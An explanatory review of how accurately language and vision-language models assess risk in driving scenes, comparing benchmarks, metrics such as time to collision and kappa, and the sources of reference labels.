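# How reliable are language models' risk assessments of driving scenes, and which errors do human review and rule checks catch?

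## What a language model is asked to judge in a driving scene

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video as input. Researchers and engineers now give both kinds of model a driving scene and ask for a risk assessment, which covers how dangerous the scene is, why, how soon someone must respond, and how. The model judges the scene from the position of one vehicle, called the ego vehicle, which shares the road with other drivers and with vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists).

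These assessments have four main uses. The first is labelling data. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents K-Risk, a collection of 31,398 dangerous traffic events, some of which include an LLM's explanation and recommended action. The second is advising drivers. *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small VLM to compose spoken warnings for truckers in four Canadian provinces. Third, test engineers can use the assessments to sort scenarios by danger before trying out an automated vehicle. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) reviews this use at length. Fourth, in some designs the assessment guides the vehicle, though in K-Risk an LLM picks the manoeuvre only in simulation.

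### Three ways of presenting the scene

The most familiar input is a camera picture. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam et al., 2026) showed three VLMs 500 single photographs of roads in Bangladesh. *DRAMA-X* (Godbole, Gao and Tu, 2025) took 5,686 scenes from dashcam footage of Tokyo. A picture shows much of what a driver relies on, such as brake lights, a puddle or a pedestrian's posture. But a single frame doesn't show speed, so nobody can calculate from it how soon two vehicles will meet.

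A bird's-eye view is a drawn map of the scene from above. In *NuRisk*, a set of 2,900 driving scenarios, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) drew the area within 30 m of the ego vehicle twice a second, with road users as coloured shapes. They used drawings instead of photographs to test reasoning alone, because darkness or an obstructed view could cause a wrong answer about a photograph. However, the drawings include only the road users that sensors and labellers have already found, and they leave out posture and gaze. They also show fast-approaching vehicles late, since a car closing at 20 m/s covers 30 m in 1.5 seconds.

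The third form is a written list of positions and speeds, which a model can read without any images. In one K-Risk event, ego vehicle 134 is in lane 10 of an urban freeway at 7.08 m/s. Vehicle 113, directly ahead, has almost stopped (0.03 m/s), and two more vehicles occupy the lane to the left. The LLM ruled out a lane change and correctly chose to decelerate. But the text that Huang and colleagues gave it already included an estimate of 1.6 s to collision and a reminder to decelerate immediately, so the example is little evidence of whether the model would have recognised the danger from the numbers alone.

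*Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues, 2026) compares three models' assessments of the same 16 seven-second scenes, all with pedestrians close to the car. Two models read only text descriptions. The third also received images, and it assigned higher severity on average and rated more scenes as elevated risk or worse. All three named pedestrians most often as the main danger. The second most frequent choice was rear-end conflict for one text model, conflict from the side for the other, and dense traffic for the model with images. The images may or may not explain why the third model's assessments differed, since the three were different models and the scenes were few.

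### The parts of an answer

In most of these studies, the model must answer in fixed fields so that a program can score its answers. The fields vary a good deal between studies.

| Study | Scene given as | Severity | Other parts of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Maruf and colleagues | One photograph | Low, medium or high | One of 12 hazard categories; immediate or latent risk; one or more of nine actions |
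| Godbole and colleagues | Camera image | Risk: yes or no | Direction in which each pedestrian or cyclist is moving; an action in free text |
| Gao and colleagues (*NuRisk*) | Series of bird's-eye views | 0 (collision) to 5 (lowest risk) | Distance and time to collision for a given road user |
| Jiang and colleagues | Four video frames, plus text on the road, the speed and forecast risks | 0 (none) to 3 (critical) | One of eight risk categories; the reason; a steering and speed decision; one spoken sentence |
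| Carvalho and colleagues | Text, for one model with images | 0 (not identified) to 6 (critical) | Type of risk; evidence used |
| Huang and colleagues | Written list | Explained in words | Cause; one of five actions |

A score of 5 is the mildest grade in *NuRisk* but the second most serious in Carvalho and colleagues' scheme, so scores from different studies cannot be converted into one another.

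Severity is how bad the harm would be, and urgency is how soon somebody has to act to avoid it. Al Maruf and colleagues separate the two by asking whether a risk is immediate or latent. A latent risk is one that may emerge later, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a vehicle. Intent is what another road user is about to do, such as cross, cut in, turn or brake. *DRAMA-X* uses simpler intent labels, which record whether a person moves left, right, towards the ego vehicle or away from it, or stands still.

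### Time to collision and time headway

Much of the testing compares a model's judgement with a number engineers calculate from motion. The most common is time to collision (TTC), the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 s. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at signalised intersections, traces the measure to a 1972 paper by Hayward and states that it assumes both road users keep their current paths and speeds.

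*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines time headway as the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the spot where the vehicle ahead is now, so it does not depend on the other vehicle's speed. Suppose the rear car in the example is doing 20 m/s and the front car 10 m/s. The headway is then 1 s. If the front car were also doing 20 m/s, the gap would not be closing and there would be no finite time to collision. The headway would still be 1 s, and the driver behind would still have little time to react if the front car braked hard.

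Time-to-brake comes closer to measuring urgency than either figure. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as the time left before braking must start. If the rear car can brake at 5 m/s², losing the surplus 10 m/s takes 2 s and uses up 10 m of the 20 m gap, so the driver has to start braking within 1 s. The fastest human brake reactions on record take about 0.7 s, according to Huang and colleagues, so a TTC of 2 s leaves even the fastest driver about 0.3 s to spare.

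*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, concludes that TTC in its usual one-dimensional form suits vehicles in the same lane. Crossing paths need a two-dimensional version. Another option for crossings is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, but nobody can observe it until the encounter is over. TTC also assumes constant speed and direction, which is a weakness in cities, where people constantly turn, yield and brake. *HERMES* cites a 2024 finding that TTC performs worse when the prediction reaches more than about two seconds ahead.

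A child hidden behind a parked van has no position in the data and therefore no TTC, and a cyclist who is about to swerve has none until the swerve begins. Huang and colleagues object to one-dimensional measures because they miss intent and context. These limits are a good reason to ask a language model, but they also mean that a model that correctly spots the hidden child can lose marks in a test scored by TTC.

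### Kinds of error

An invented scene helps distinguish the errors. The ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s on a wet street with a solid centre line, which drivers there may not cross. A cyclist is riding close to the kerb 15 m ahead, at 5 m/s. A parked van blocks her way 10 m further on, and she glances over her shoulder. A car is approaching in the other lane. In 2 s the cyclist will reach the van, and the ego vehicle will be only 5 m behind her. A sound assessment would identify the cyclist as the main danger, predict that she will pull out, rate the severity as high, and recommend slowing now and staying behind her.

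| Error | What the model might answer in this scene |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated hazard | A pedestrian is stepping onto a zebra crossing (the street has no crossing and no pedestrian) |
| Missed agent | The parked van narrows the road; no mention of the cyclist |
| Wrong severity | The cyclist may pull out, but the risk is low |
| Wrong urgency | The cyclist is a serious danger to keep in mind further along the road |
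| Wrong intent | The cyclist will stop behind the van |
| Action that breaks a rule | Overtake the cyclist now by crossing the solid line |
| Right answer with a false reason | Slow down and stay behind, because the van is pulling out |

One error often leads to others. A model that misses the cyclist will probably also get the severity and urgency wrong, and scoring only its severity rating would not reveal the cause. The hallucinated crossing is a realistic error. Al Maruf and colleagues worry that models will hallucinate zebra crossings, lane lines and traffic lights on streets that have none, because these features are common in their training images.

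The false reason is the hardest to catch because any test that scores only the grade or the action will mark the answer correct. The same advice would fail on a street with the cyclist but no van. DriveBench tested models with clean images, damaged images and no image. Al Maruf and colleagues cite it as evidence that plausible driving answers can come from general knowledge instead of the picture.

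### Miss rate, false-alarm rate, agreement and kappa

The miss rate is the share of risky scenes for which the model gives no correct warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of risk-free scenes for which it gives a warning. Jiang and colleagues' trucking model missed 15.4% of the risks and gave a warning in 27.7% of the segments without one. The false-alarm rate includes both hallucinated hazards and real objects whose severity the model overrated. Of the 30 false alarms that Jiang and colleagues examined, 29 were of the second kind, with warnings about real vehicles that were far ahead or in the next lane.

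Raw agreement is the share of all scenes on which the model's answer matches the reference label, the answer the testers treat as correct. It is badly misleading when danger is rare. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 scenes are dangerous, and three models each agree with the reference labels 90% of the time.

| Invented model | Dangers caught (of 100) | False warnings (of 900) | Raw agreement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Kappa |
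|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 0 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Warns sparingly | 50 | 50 | 90% | 50% | 5.6% | 0.44 |
| Warns readily | 90 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.59 |

Cohen's kappa, in the last column, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The sparing model and the labels each mark 10% of scenes as dangerous. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on "dangerous" in 1% of scenes (0.1 × 0.1) and on "safe" in 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is the sum, 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

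Published test sets tend to be lopsided the other way, because their makers look for dangerous scenes. Of the 500 photographs in *BD-HazardVLM*, 445 contain a hazard, so a program that always answered "hazard" would score 89.0%. The three VLMs scored between 88.0% and 89.2%. The one with the best severity score, 61.2%, recognised none of the 58 high-severity scenes. In *DRAMA-X*, 97% of scenes are risky, and Godbole and colleagues sensibly report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on risky and safe scenes.

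Kappa can also mislead. For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted version that penalizes larger errors more heavily. Gao and colleagues report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.89 on *NuRisk* for a model that gave the exact risk score only 33% of the time. Their own specially trained model gave the exact score 41% of the time but had a weighted kappa of only 0.28, so the two measures rank the models in opposite order. The 0.89 is also hard to reconcile with the same model's published average error of 1.23 levels on a six-level scale. If the exact-score rate, average error and weighted kappa all came from the same whole-number answers, the kappa could be no higher than about 0.83.

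### Where the reference labels come from

All of these measures treat the reference label as correct, but it can be wrong. Labels calculated from motion data are consistent and easy to produce in bulk, but tracking errors carry over into them. Salah and colleagues warn that a sensing system can do well on standard detection tests and still produce tracks too unstable for safety analysis, because it loses people behind obstacles or confuses one road user with another. Even with clean data, the result depends on how TTC is calculated. In the freeway event from K-Risk, the record gives a TTC of 1.6 s for the ego vehicle and 1.45 s for the vehicle ahead, for the same impending collision in the same frame. Dividing the distance between the vehicles' centres by the closing speed gives about 2.1 s, which would fall outside the 2 s limit that Huang and colleagues use for extreme risk.

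The intent labels in *DRAMA-X* are also calculated. Software tracks each person through the video, subtracts the camera's movement and records the direction of the remaining motion. The labels therefore capture how someone moved rather than what a person waiting at the kerb intended.

Human labels can account for cues such as a glance over the shoulder or the possibility of a child behind a van. But they depend on who assigns them, and people disagree, especially about severity and urgency. For *BD-HazardVLM*, four undergraduates each labelled a quarter of the photographs, and two of them then reviewed the whole set. Because no two people labelled every picture independently, Al Maruf and colleagues publish no agreement figure and advise readers to treat the scores as relative to their labels. Some projects divide the work between people and a model. For the 6,000 road images used in *Safety4DM*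 (2026), professional annotators set the risk level, Google's Gemini-3-Pro drafted the reasoning, and annotators corrected the draft.

Sometimes the reference label is a model's answer. Jiang and colleagues label whether a stretch of road carried a risk using a questionnaire that another VLM filled in, or a forecast when the questionnaire answers showed no risk. On separate truck recordings with known answers, that VLM averaged 81% accuracy. The trucking model's 15.4% miss rate therefore measures how often its output differed from another model's assessment of the road, and a hazard that neither model identified does not count as a miss.

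## Tests against calculated collision risk

Reference labels calculated from recorded or simulated motion need no annotators, so tests that use them can be very large.

### How NuRisk grades each road user

Gao and colleagues released *NuRisk* in September 2025. It includes 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's open dataset and 850 from nuScenes, both recorded by cars with sensors, mostly during ordinary driving. Another 1,000 scenarios, from a simulator called CommonRoad, add collisions and other dangerous situations. Each sample covers one road user, so the roughly 2,900 scenarios yield 1.1 million samples, only about 64,000 of them from the simulator.

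A program calculates the labels in five steps:

1. It reads off positions twice a second and works out velocities and accelerations from them.
2. It converts each road user's position into a distance ahead of or behind the ego vehicle and a distance to the side.
3. It calculates a TTC for both directions.
4. It compares the distances with one threshold and the TTCs with another, which gives two risk grades.
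5. It combines the two grades, with weights, into a score from 0 (collision) to 5 (lowest risk).

The weights given to distance and time to collision (TTC) matter when the two grades differ. If two cars are stopped 2 m apart in adjacent lanes, for example, the distance grade is serious, but the TTC grade is mild because there is no finite TTC.

Gao and colleagues gave the models only the bird's-eye drawings and asked them to work out the score, distances and times for a given road user. They first asked seven models the question alone, then added an explanation of the safety measures and their thresholds, then an instruction to reason step by step, and finally some worked examples.

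| Model | Exact score, bare question | Measures explained | Best of the four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 33% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 22% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 13% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% | 12% | 22% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14% | 20% | 21% |

When given only the question, five of the seven models did worse than random guessing among the six scores, which would be right 17% of the time. Explaining the measures more than doubled the accuracy of both Gemini models but lowered GPT-5-Mini's. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned step by step, its accuracy slipped to 31% and its average response time rose from 45 to 95 seconds.

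Gao and colleagues also scored the models' distance and time estimates directly, accepting any answer within 0.5 m or 0.5 s of the calculated value. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other commercial models scored zero on all of these spatio-temporal measures. Scores of exactly zero are a little suspicious, because some vehicles drive directly ahead of the ego vehicle, and a model that always gave the sideways distance as 0 m should sometimes be correct. The models may have used an answer format or a reference point that the scoring program was not written to handle.

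The figures for InternVL3-8B also suggest that some answers are missing. With all the added help, it gave the exact score 19% of the time. A wrong whole-number answer is off by at least one level, so the average error should be at least 0.81 levels, but the published figure is 0.33. Perhaps Gao and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong but left them out of the average. If so, some of the low accuracy comes from models failing to fill in the form properly rather than misjudging the danger.

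### Supplying the numbers

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues added text listing the position, velocity and acceleration of the ego vehicle and the vehicles near it. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave the exact score 92% of the time, up from 33% with the drawings alone. The drawings now hardly mattered, since the model was still exact 91% of the time with a single drawing instead of a series.

This is good evidence that Flash could apply the scoring rule and that its trouble was reading distances and speeds from the drawings. It is much weaker evidence that the model can judge danger, because the prompt contained the thresholds as well as the quantities, which made the task close to a calculation that ordinary software does without error. If the published figures all cover the same answers, the 8% that were still wrong missed by about 2.4 levels on average, enough to turn a serious risk into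 a mild one.

The smaller open models gained much less from the numbers. InternVL3-8B reached 39% at best and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 25%. Gao and colleagues blame the length of the added text, which these models handle badly.

The way the numbers are written also matters, as Gao, Piccinini and colleagues found in *From Words to Collisions* (2025), an earlier experiment by much the same team. They ran 6,000 scenarios in CommonRoad with a motion planner steering the ego vehicle, which reached its goal safely in more than 4,700 and hit another road user in about 1,000. They randomly picked 100 collisions and 100 safe runs, converted each into text, and asked three language models whether the ego vehicle had collided.

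The researchers wrote two versions of the text. One listed every road user's position, speed, heading and acceleration in map coordinates. The other described each road user as seen from the ego vehicle and added plain statements about motion, for instance that an obstacle was approaching from the front.

In a second task, closer to what a warning system has to do, the models had to predict from the current state and the previous second whether the scene would soon become safety-critical. The labels came from TTC and the minimum distance to collision. The table shows the results with all the prompting aids switched on.

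| Task and model | Map coordinates: missed | Map coordinates: false alarms | Seen from ego vehicle: missed | Seen from ego vehicle: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| Collision, GPT-4o | 99% | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| Collision, DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 2% | 3% | 18% |
| Near-future danger, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 1% | 16% | 18% |
| Near-future danger, GPT-4o | 78% | 9% | 15% | 24% |
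| Near-future danger, DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 2% | 11% | 16% |

When the text gave map coordinates, the models missed nearly every collision, even though it included the positions of both vehicles throughout the run. *NuRisk* therefore does not show that having the numbers is enough for models to reason well. The models did better with the second version of the text partly because the conversion software had already computed part of the risk assessment, for example that a vehicle was approaching from the front.

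The prompting aids also reduced missed collisions but increased false alarms. Without them, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 46% of collisions in the ego-centred text and raised no false alarms. With them, it missed 4% but raised false alarms on 20% of the safe runs. Half the runs in this test ended in a collision, which makes the trade-off look better than it would on the full set. With roughly 1,000 collisions and 4,700 safe runs, the same rates would give about 960 correct warnings and 940 false ones.

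Gao and colleagues did not compare the models with conventional risk formulas because those formulas had produced the reference labels. A conventional program would, by definition, score perfectly on the near-future task. The language models took several seconds per answer, which the team considers too slow for use in a moving vehicle.

### Reading motion from images

*NuRisk* combines several skills in one score, so it cannot show exactly where models misread images. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) tested a far simpler skill by showing six open video models simulated clips of a car and asking whether it was driving forwards or backwards. All six answered "forwards" every time, including for the 200 clips in which the car was reversing. On 20 real clips filmed from inside a car, they again got exactly half right.

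One of the six was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Gao and colleagues had also tested. Sreeram and colleagues trained a small classifier on the image data as it passed to the language part of the model. The classifier correctly distinguished forwards from backwards in 97.5% of new clips. After brief extra training, all six models answered the question correctly every time. The cues therefore seem to have been present inside the models before this training, without reaching their answers. But Sreeram and colleagues did not test whether a single frame would have been enough, and the classifier may have picked up some peculiarity of the simulated images instead of motion.

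*Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (2026) found that models can interpret the current traffic correctly and still contradict themselves about what happens next. Whether two vehicles collide often depends on a timing difference of a second or less, so a model that correctly identifies both drivers' intentions can still misjudge the risk.

Extra training helped less on *NuRisk*'s harder questions. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50,000 of their samples, and its accuracy from drawings alone rose from 14% to 41.1%. It also began to score on the measures where the commercial models had scored zero:

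| Quantity | Within 0.5 m or 0.5 s |
|---|---|
| Distance ahead or behind | 34.1% |
| Distance to the side | 26.0% |
| TTC ahead or behind | 27.0% |
| TTC to the side | 26.4% |

The researchers take this as proof that the model has learned how motion causes risk. That is generous, because the model still gets the time to collision wrong in nearly three out of four cases. It also took an average of 10.2 seconds to answer, so a collision 2 seconds away would happen well before the answer arrived.

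### Newer models on nuReasoning

*NuRisk*'s scores describe models from 2025 and are weak evidence of how well current ones would do. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several later models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used camera images from several angles and moments instead of the drawings used in *NuRisk*, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The images come from clips recorded in US cities, including Las Vegas and Boston, by the fleet of Motional, a developer of automated vehicles. The clips show unusual situations, such as roadworks or a pedestrian in the road, that made the vehicle change its behaviour.

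The test has 16,437 questions in four categories:

- **Geometry** (6,578 questions) covers where things are and how far away.
- **Motion** (3,172) covers speeds, future paths, and whether and when two paths will conflict.
- **Driving** (2,619) covers the right manoeuvre, the reason for it, and traffic lights and signals.
- **Counterfactual** (4,068) asks how risky an action would have been that the vehicle did not take.

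The geometry and motion labels come mainly from maps and from tracks measured with lidar, a laser sensor. The counterfactual labels are judgements under written guidelines, which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted and human experts reviewed. A high counterfactual score therefore means agreement with those guidelines rather than with a calculated result.

In the table, "choice" is the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly and "number" is the share of numerical answers within a set tolerance. All figures are percentages.

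| Model | Geometry: choice | Geometry: number | Motion: choice | Motion: number | Driving: choice | Counterfactual: choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 3.9 | 72.9 | 12.3 | 54.9 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6 | 3.6 | 72.0 | 11.0 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 41.5 | 2.8 | 68.8 | 13.1 | 49.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.2 | 2.8 | 71.8 | 11.7 | 53.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 92.0 | 37.1 | 92.1 | 25.8 | 70.0 | 81.6 |
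| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 48.3 | 5.7 | 42.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 92.5 | 36.9 | 92.2 | 24.4 | 78.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.9 | 4.6 | 74.9 | 5.3 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 93.3 | 37.2 | 92.5 | 25.8 | 74.4 | 83.4 |

Before training, every model was far better at choosing an answer than at producing a number. Training on the *nuReasoning* data helped with some of the numbers used to calculate time to collision (TTC), but not with others.

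| Quantity | Tolerance | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to an object | 1 m plus 5% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 74.9% |
| Speed of an object | 1 m/s plus 5% | 16.1% | 14.5% | 31.5% |
| Time until paths conflict | 0.5 s plus 5% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 16.2% |

Even after training, five out of six answers about time until a conflict were wrong. Predicting an object's path over the next five seconds was even harder. The best of the trained models kept its average error within 5 m for only 18.5% of objects.

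The multiple-choice scores for motion are much higher, but they probably overstate how well the model understands conflicts. Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 99.6% of the questions about whether a conflict would occur and 97.6% of those about whether two paths would cross, yet it could time only 7% of conflicts. Nearly all the questions of these two types probably have the same correct answer, so a model could score well by always giving it. Without them, the model's score on the motion choices drops from 71.8% to about 36%.

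Some of the low scores are also misleading. The published totals imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered at most one of 327 questions about the number of nearby lanes and crosswalks. The model recognises traffic scenes well enough that it can probably count lanes, but its definition of "nearby" may differ from the map's. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the lane questions from 0% to 98.2%. At least part of the gain from training may therefore come from familiarity with the test's conventions, and that part would not carry over to a different road map or a differently worded question.

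Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 38.3% on counterfactual questions, even though it had drafted the labels. On the largest group of these questions, which ask for a grade of safe, suboptimal or unsafe, it scored 37.7%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. When it drafted the labels, it also had measured positions, map data and the path the vehicle later took. The comparison is rough because people corrected the drafts, but it fits the pattern in *NuRisk* that a model is much more useful with measurements than with pictures alone.

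### When the formula is wrong

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, 15 m ahead of the car and 2 m to the side of its path, looking at a bus that is about to leave from the other side of the road. A formula that assumes steady motion predicts that the car will pass her with 2 m to spare. A model that predicts she will run for the bus can therefore lose marks, even if she does run a second later.

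Huang, Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem. They base their motion labels on the path each road user actually took where the data include it, and otherwise assume constant velocity. But a recording contains only one outcome. If the pedestrian waits for the next bus, the data contain no conflict, and a sensible warning about her counts as a false alarm. The same can happen if the ego vehicle slows down early enough to let her cross.

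Studies that use the same formula may still use different limits. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving scenarios, uses a TTC limit of 0.5 s for unsafe events and 1.0 s for near misses. K-Risk's limit for extreme risk is 2 s. At a TTC of 1.5 s, the answer "extremely dangerous" would therefore be right by K-Risk's standard but wrong by *AgentDrive*'s.

Better formulas can reduce these errors. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) proposes a measure that adjusts the required safety margin to the situation, and finds that it agrees with collision labels better than existing measures do. But the measure is still based on how close road users came to an unsafe state, so it can miss earlier signs of risk, such as a pedestrian glancing at a departing bus.

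## Tests against human judgements of hazard, urgency and intent

People can judge details that a formula leaves out, such as a pedestrian at the kerb watching her bus instead of the traffic. A model scores well against human labels if its risk ratings match the labellers', whether or not the scenes would have ended in a crash.

### Risk ratings of still pictures

Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024), in *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, compared people's risk ratings with those of GPT-4V, the model OpenAI used to add image input to ChatGPT in September 2023. They used 210 photographs taken from a car on German roads. For an earlier study, 1,378 online workers had each rated 100 of these photographs from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk), which gave about 650 ratings per photograph. GPT-4V is long obsolete, but the study still shows how much a model's ratings can depend on how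 researchers ask for them.

When GPT-4V saw one picture at a time, its average ratings had a correlation of only 0.38 with people's, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. It put the risk at 20 out of 100 in 73.7% of its answers. The table shows some of the 24 prompts that Driessen and colleagues tried with four random pictures at a time, so that GPT-4V could compare them.

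| What the prompt asked GPT-4V to rate, from 0 to 100 | Correlation with people's risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own driving here | −0.76 |
| Stress | 0.73 |
| Risk | 0.70 |
| Probability of a collision | 0.69 |
| Traffic density | 0.42 |
| Risk to pedestrians | 0.13 |
| How quickly a driver should react | −0.16 |

The figure for confidence is negative because a high score means the driver would feel safe. Combining the answers to all 24 prompts into one score raised the correlation to 0.78. But that score draws on about 440 assessments of each picture, whereas a warning system has to judge a scene once, with no other scenes beside it. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. If a model rated every scene 30 points too low, the correlation would still be 0.78, but the model would hardly ever give a warning.

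The prompt about reaction speed comes closest to measuring urgency. GPT-4V had a slight tendency to call for faster reactions in scenes that the workers rated as less risky. This is not necessarily a mistake. The workers gave lower risk ratings to pictures taken at higher speed, probably because drivers speed up on empty roads, and a fast driver has to react quickly. The workers never rated urgency, so the model's answers can't be checked against human ratings of it.

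Three much simpler measurements did nearly as well as GPT-4V. The number of people in the picture, the average size of the detected objects and the car's speed together gave a correlation of 0.75. Without the speed, which neither the workers nor GPT-4V had, it was 0.62. Adding GPT-4V's combined score to all three measurements raised the correlation to 0.83, so the score added information that the measurements lacked.

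*Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a smaller comparison of the later ChatGPT-4o with two human raters on 200 traffic images. It concludes that well-designed prompts can approximate human judgements of visibility, traffic density and stop signs. But the researchers used these images mainly to develop the prompts, so agreement could well be lower on new images.

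### The UK driving theory test

Learner drivers in the UK must pass a knowledge test and a hazard perception test. Pei, Wu and colleagues tested language models on both in *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*.

The knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions, for example about what to do when parked vehicles block the view at a junction. GPT-4o correctly answered 96.6% of 617 practice questions in text and 79.8% of 109 questions with a picture. Pei and colleagues average the two percentages to get 88.2%, just above the pass mark of 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 85.2% on the same calculation, just below the pass mark. If every question counts equally, as in the real test, GPT-4o scores 94.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 90.9%, so both pass.

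In the hazard perception test, learners watch one-minute clips and respond when they see a developing hazard, one that will require the driver to change speed or direction. Each hazard is worth up to five points, and slower responses score less. Pei and colleagues shortened 54 such clips, converted them into frames 0.2 s apart, and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to mark each frame as hazard or no hazard.

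| Model | Hazard frames missed | Hazard-free frames flagged | Frames correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 272 (0.7%) | 1,139 of 1,223 (93.1%) | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 of 272 (2.6%) | 962 of 1,223 (78.7%) | 35.2% |

GPT-4o missed almost nothing because it flagged 94% of all frames. Its flags were correct 19.2% of the time, compared with 18.2% if it had flagged every frame.

Pei and colleagues report that both models failed, but that result depends on how they converted the frames into a test score. They counted a hazard as detected if the model's alarm overlapped with it enough, measuring overlap as the time the two shared divided by the total time covered by either. When the required overlap was 20%, GPT-4o earned every available point, even though nearly half its alarms matched no hazard. At 50%, it earned about half the points, below the 59% a human car driver needs to pass. Learners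 taking the official test respond with clicks, which have no duration, so the test can't be used to choose the right threshold. The frame counts are better evidence, and they show that the model was poor at identifying when a hazard begins.

In one false alarm, a pedestrian was standing on the pavement near the kerb. GPT-4o warned that the pedestrian might cross and recommended slowing down. Pei and colleagues call this overly conservative. It is by the test's definition, because no hazard had begun to develop, though a cautious driving instructor might have given much the same advice.

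### Hazard category, timing, severity and action

Al Maruf and colleagues would probably count a pedestrian like that as a latent risk, because their labels for 500 Bangladeshi road scenes include dangers that have not yet emerged. They tested three small open models without extra training. Where the published counts allow it, the last column of the table shows what a program would score by always giving whichever single answer scores best.

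| Part of the answer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.6 | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard category correct | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 41.0% ("rickshaw or easybike") |
| Timing correct | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 80.8% ("latent") |
| Severity correct | 58.8% | 61.2% | 49.8% | – |
| High-severity scenes recognised | 5.2% | 0% | 22.4% | – |
| At least one action in common | 66.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% | – |
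| Exactly the right set of actions | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | – |

None of the models did better on hazard category than giving the same answer for every picture would have. Qwen nearly did this, choosing the category for rickshaws and easybikes (battery-powered three-wheelers) for 426 of the 500 pictures. It seems to have reported the most conspicuous vehicle rather than the main danger. In one high-severity scene, the labellers chose a pedestrian as the main hazard, but all three models focused on a rickshaw and rated the severity as medium.

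The models' scores for actions look better if one match is enough, but the models constantly recommended "slow down" and "prepare to brake", which suit most hazardous scenes. They had much more trouble with advice that depends on the scene, such as not overtaking or watching the space behind a parked bus.

The labellers also judged that 64.8% of the pictures might lead a model to hallucinate in general, and that 57.0% might lead it to assume features of Western roads that are not there, such as lane markings. When asked whether each scene carried these risks, the models recognised at most 0.3% of the scenes with the first risk and 1.8% of those with the second. These figures do not measure how often the models hallucinated, because a model can miss a risk and still describe the road correctly, and Al Maruf and colleagues did not check the descriptions for invented objects.

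Misreading the pictures can't fully explain such low timing scores. The models had four options (immediate, latent, both or none), so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. MiniCPM answered "both" for 283 pictures and "immediate" for the other 217, while the labellers never used "both". A model that scores so far below chance is probably interpreting the options differently from the labellers, and a few worked examples in the prompt might have corrected this.

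Timing and severity are harder to score than category because a photograph can show a rickshaw but not the speed of the car carrying the camera. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb 20 m ahead. At 5 m/s the driver will reach her in 4 s and can ease off. At 15 m/s the driver has 1.3 s, and a collision would do far more harm. The same photograph could therefore deserve "latent, medium" or "immediate, high". Severity also needs a shared scale. Two people who agree on everything they see in a picture can still draw the line between medium and high in different places, and GPT-4V's tendency to answer "20" suggests that models lack a natural scale too.

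Category labels also involve judgement, since a busy street may contain a rickshaw, a pedestrian and a bus that blocks the view, and the labellers had to choose one. But a reviewer can usually show that a category is wrong by pointing to something in the scene, which may not be possible when the dispute is over a rating of "medium".

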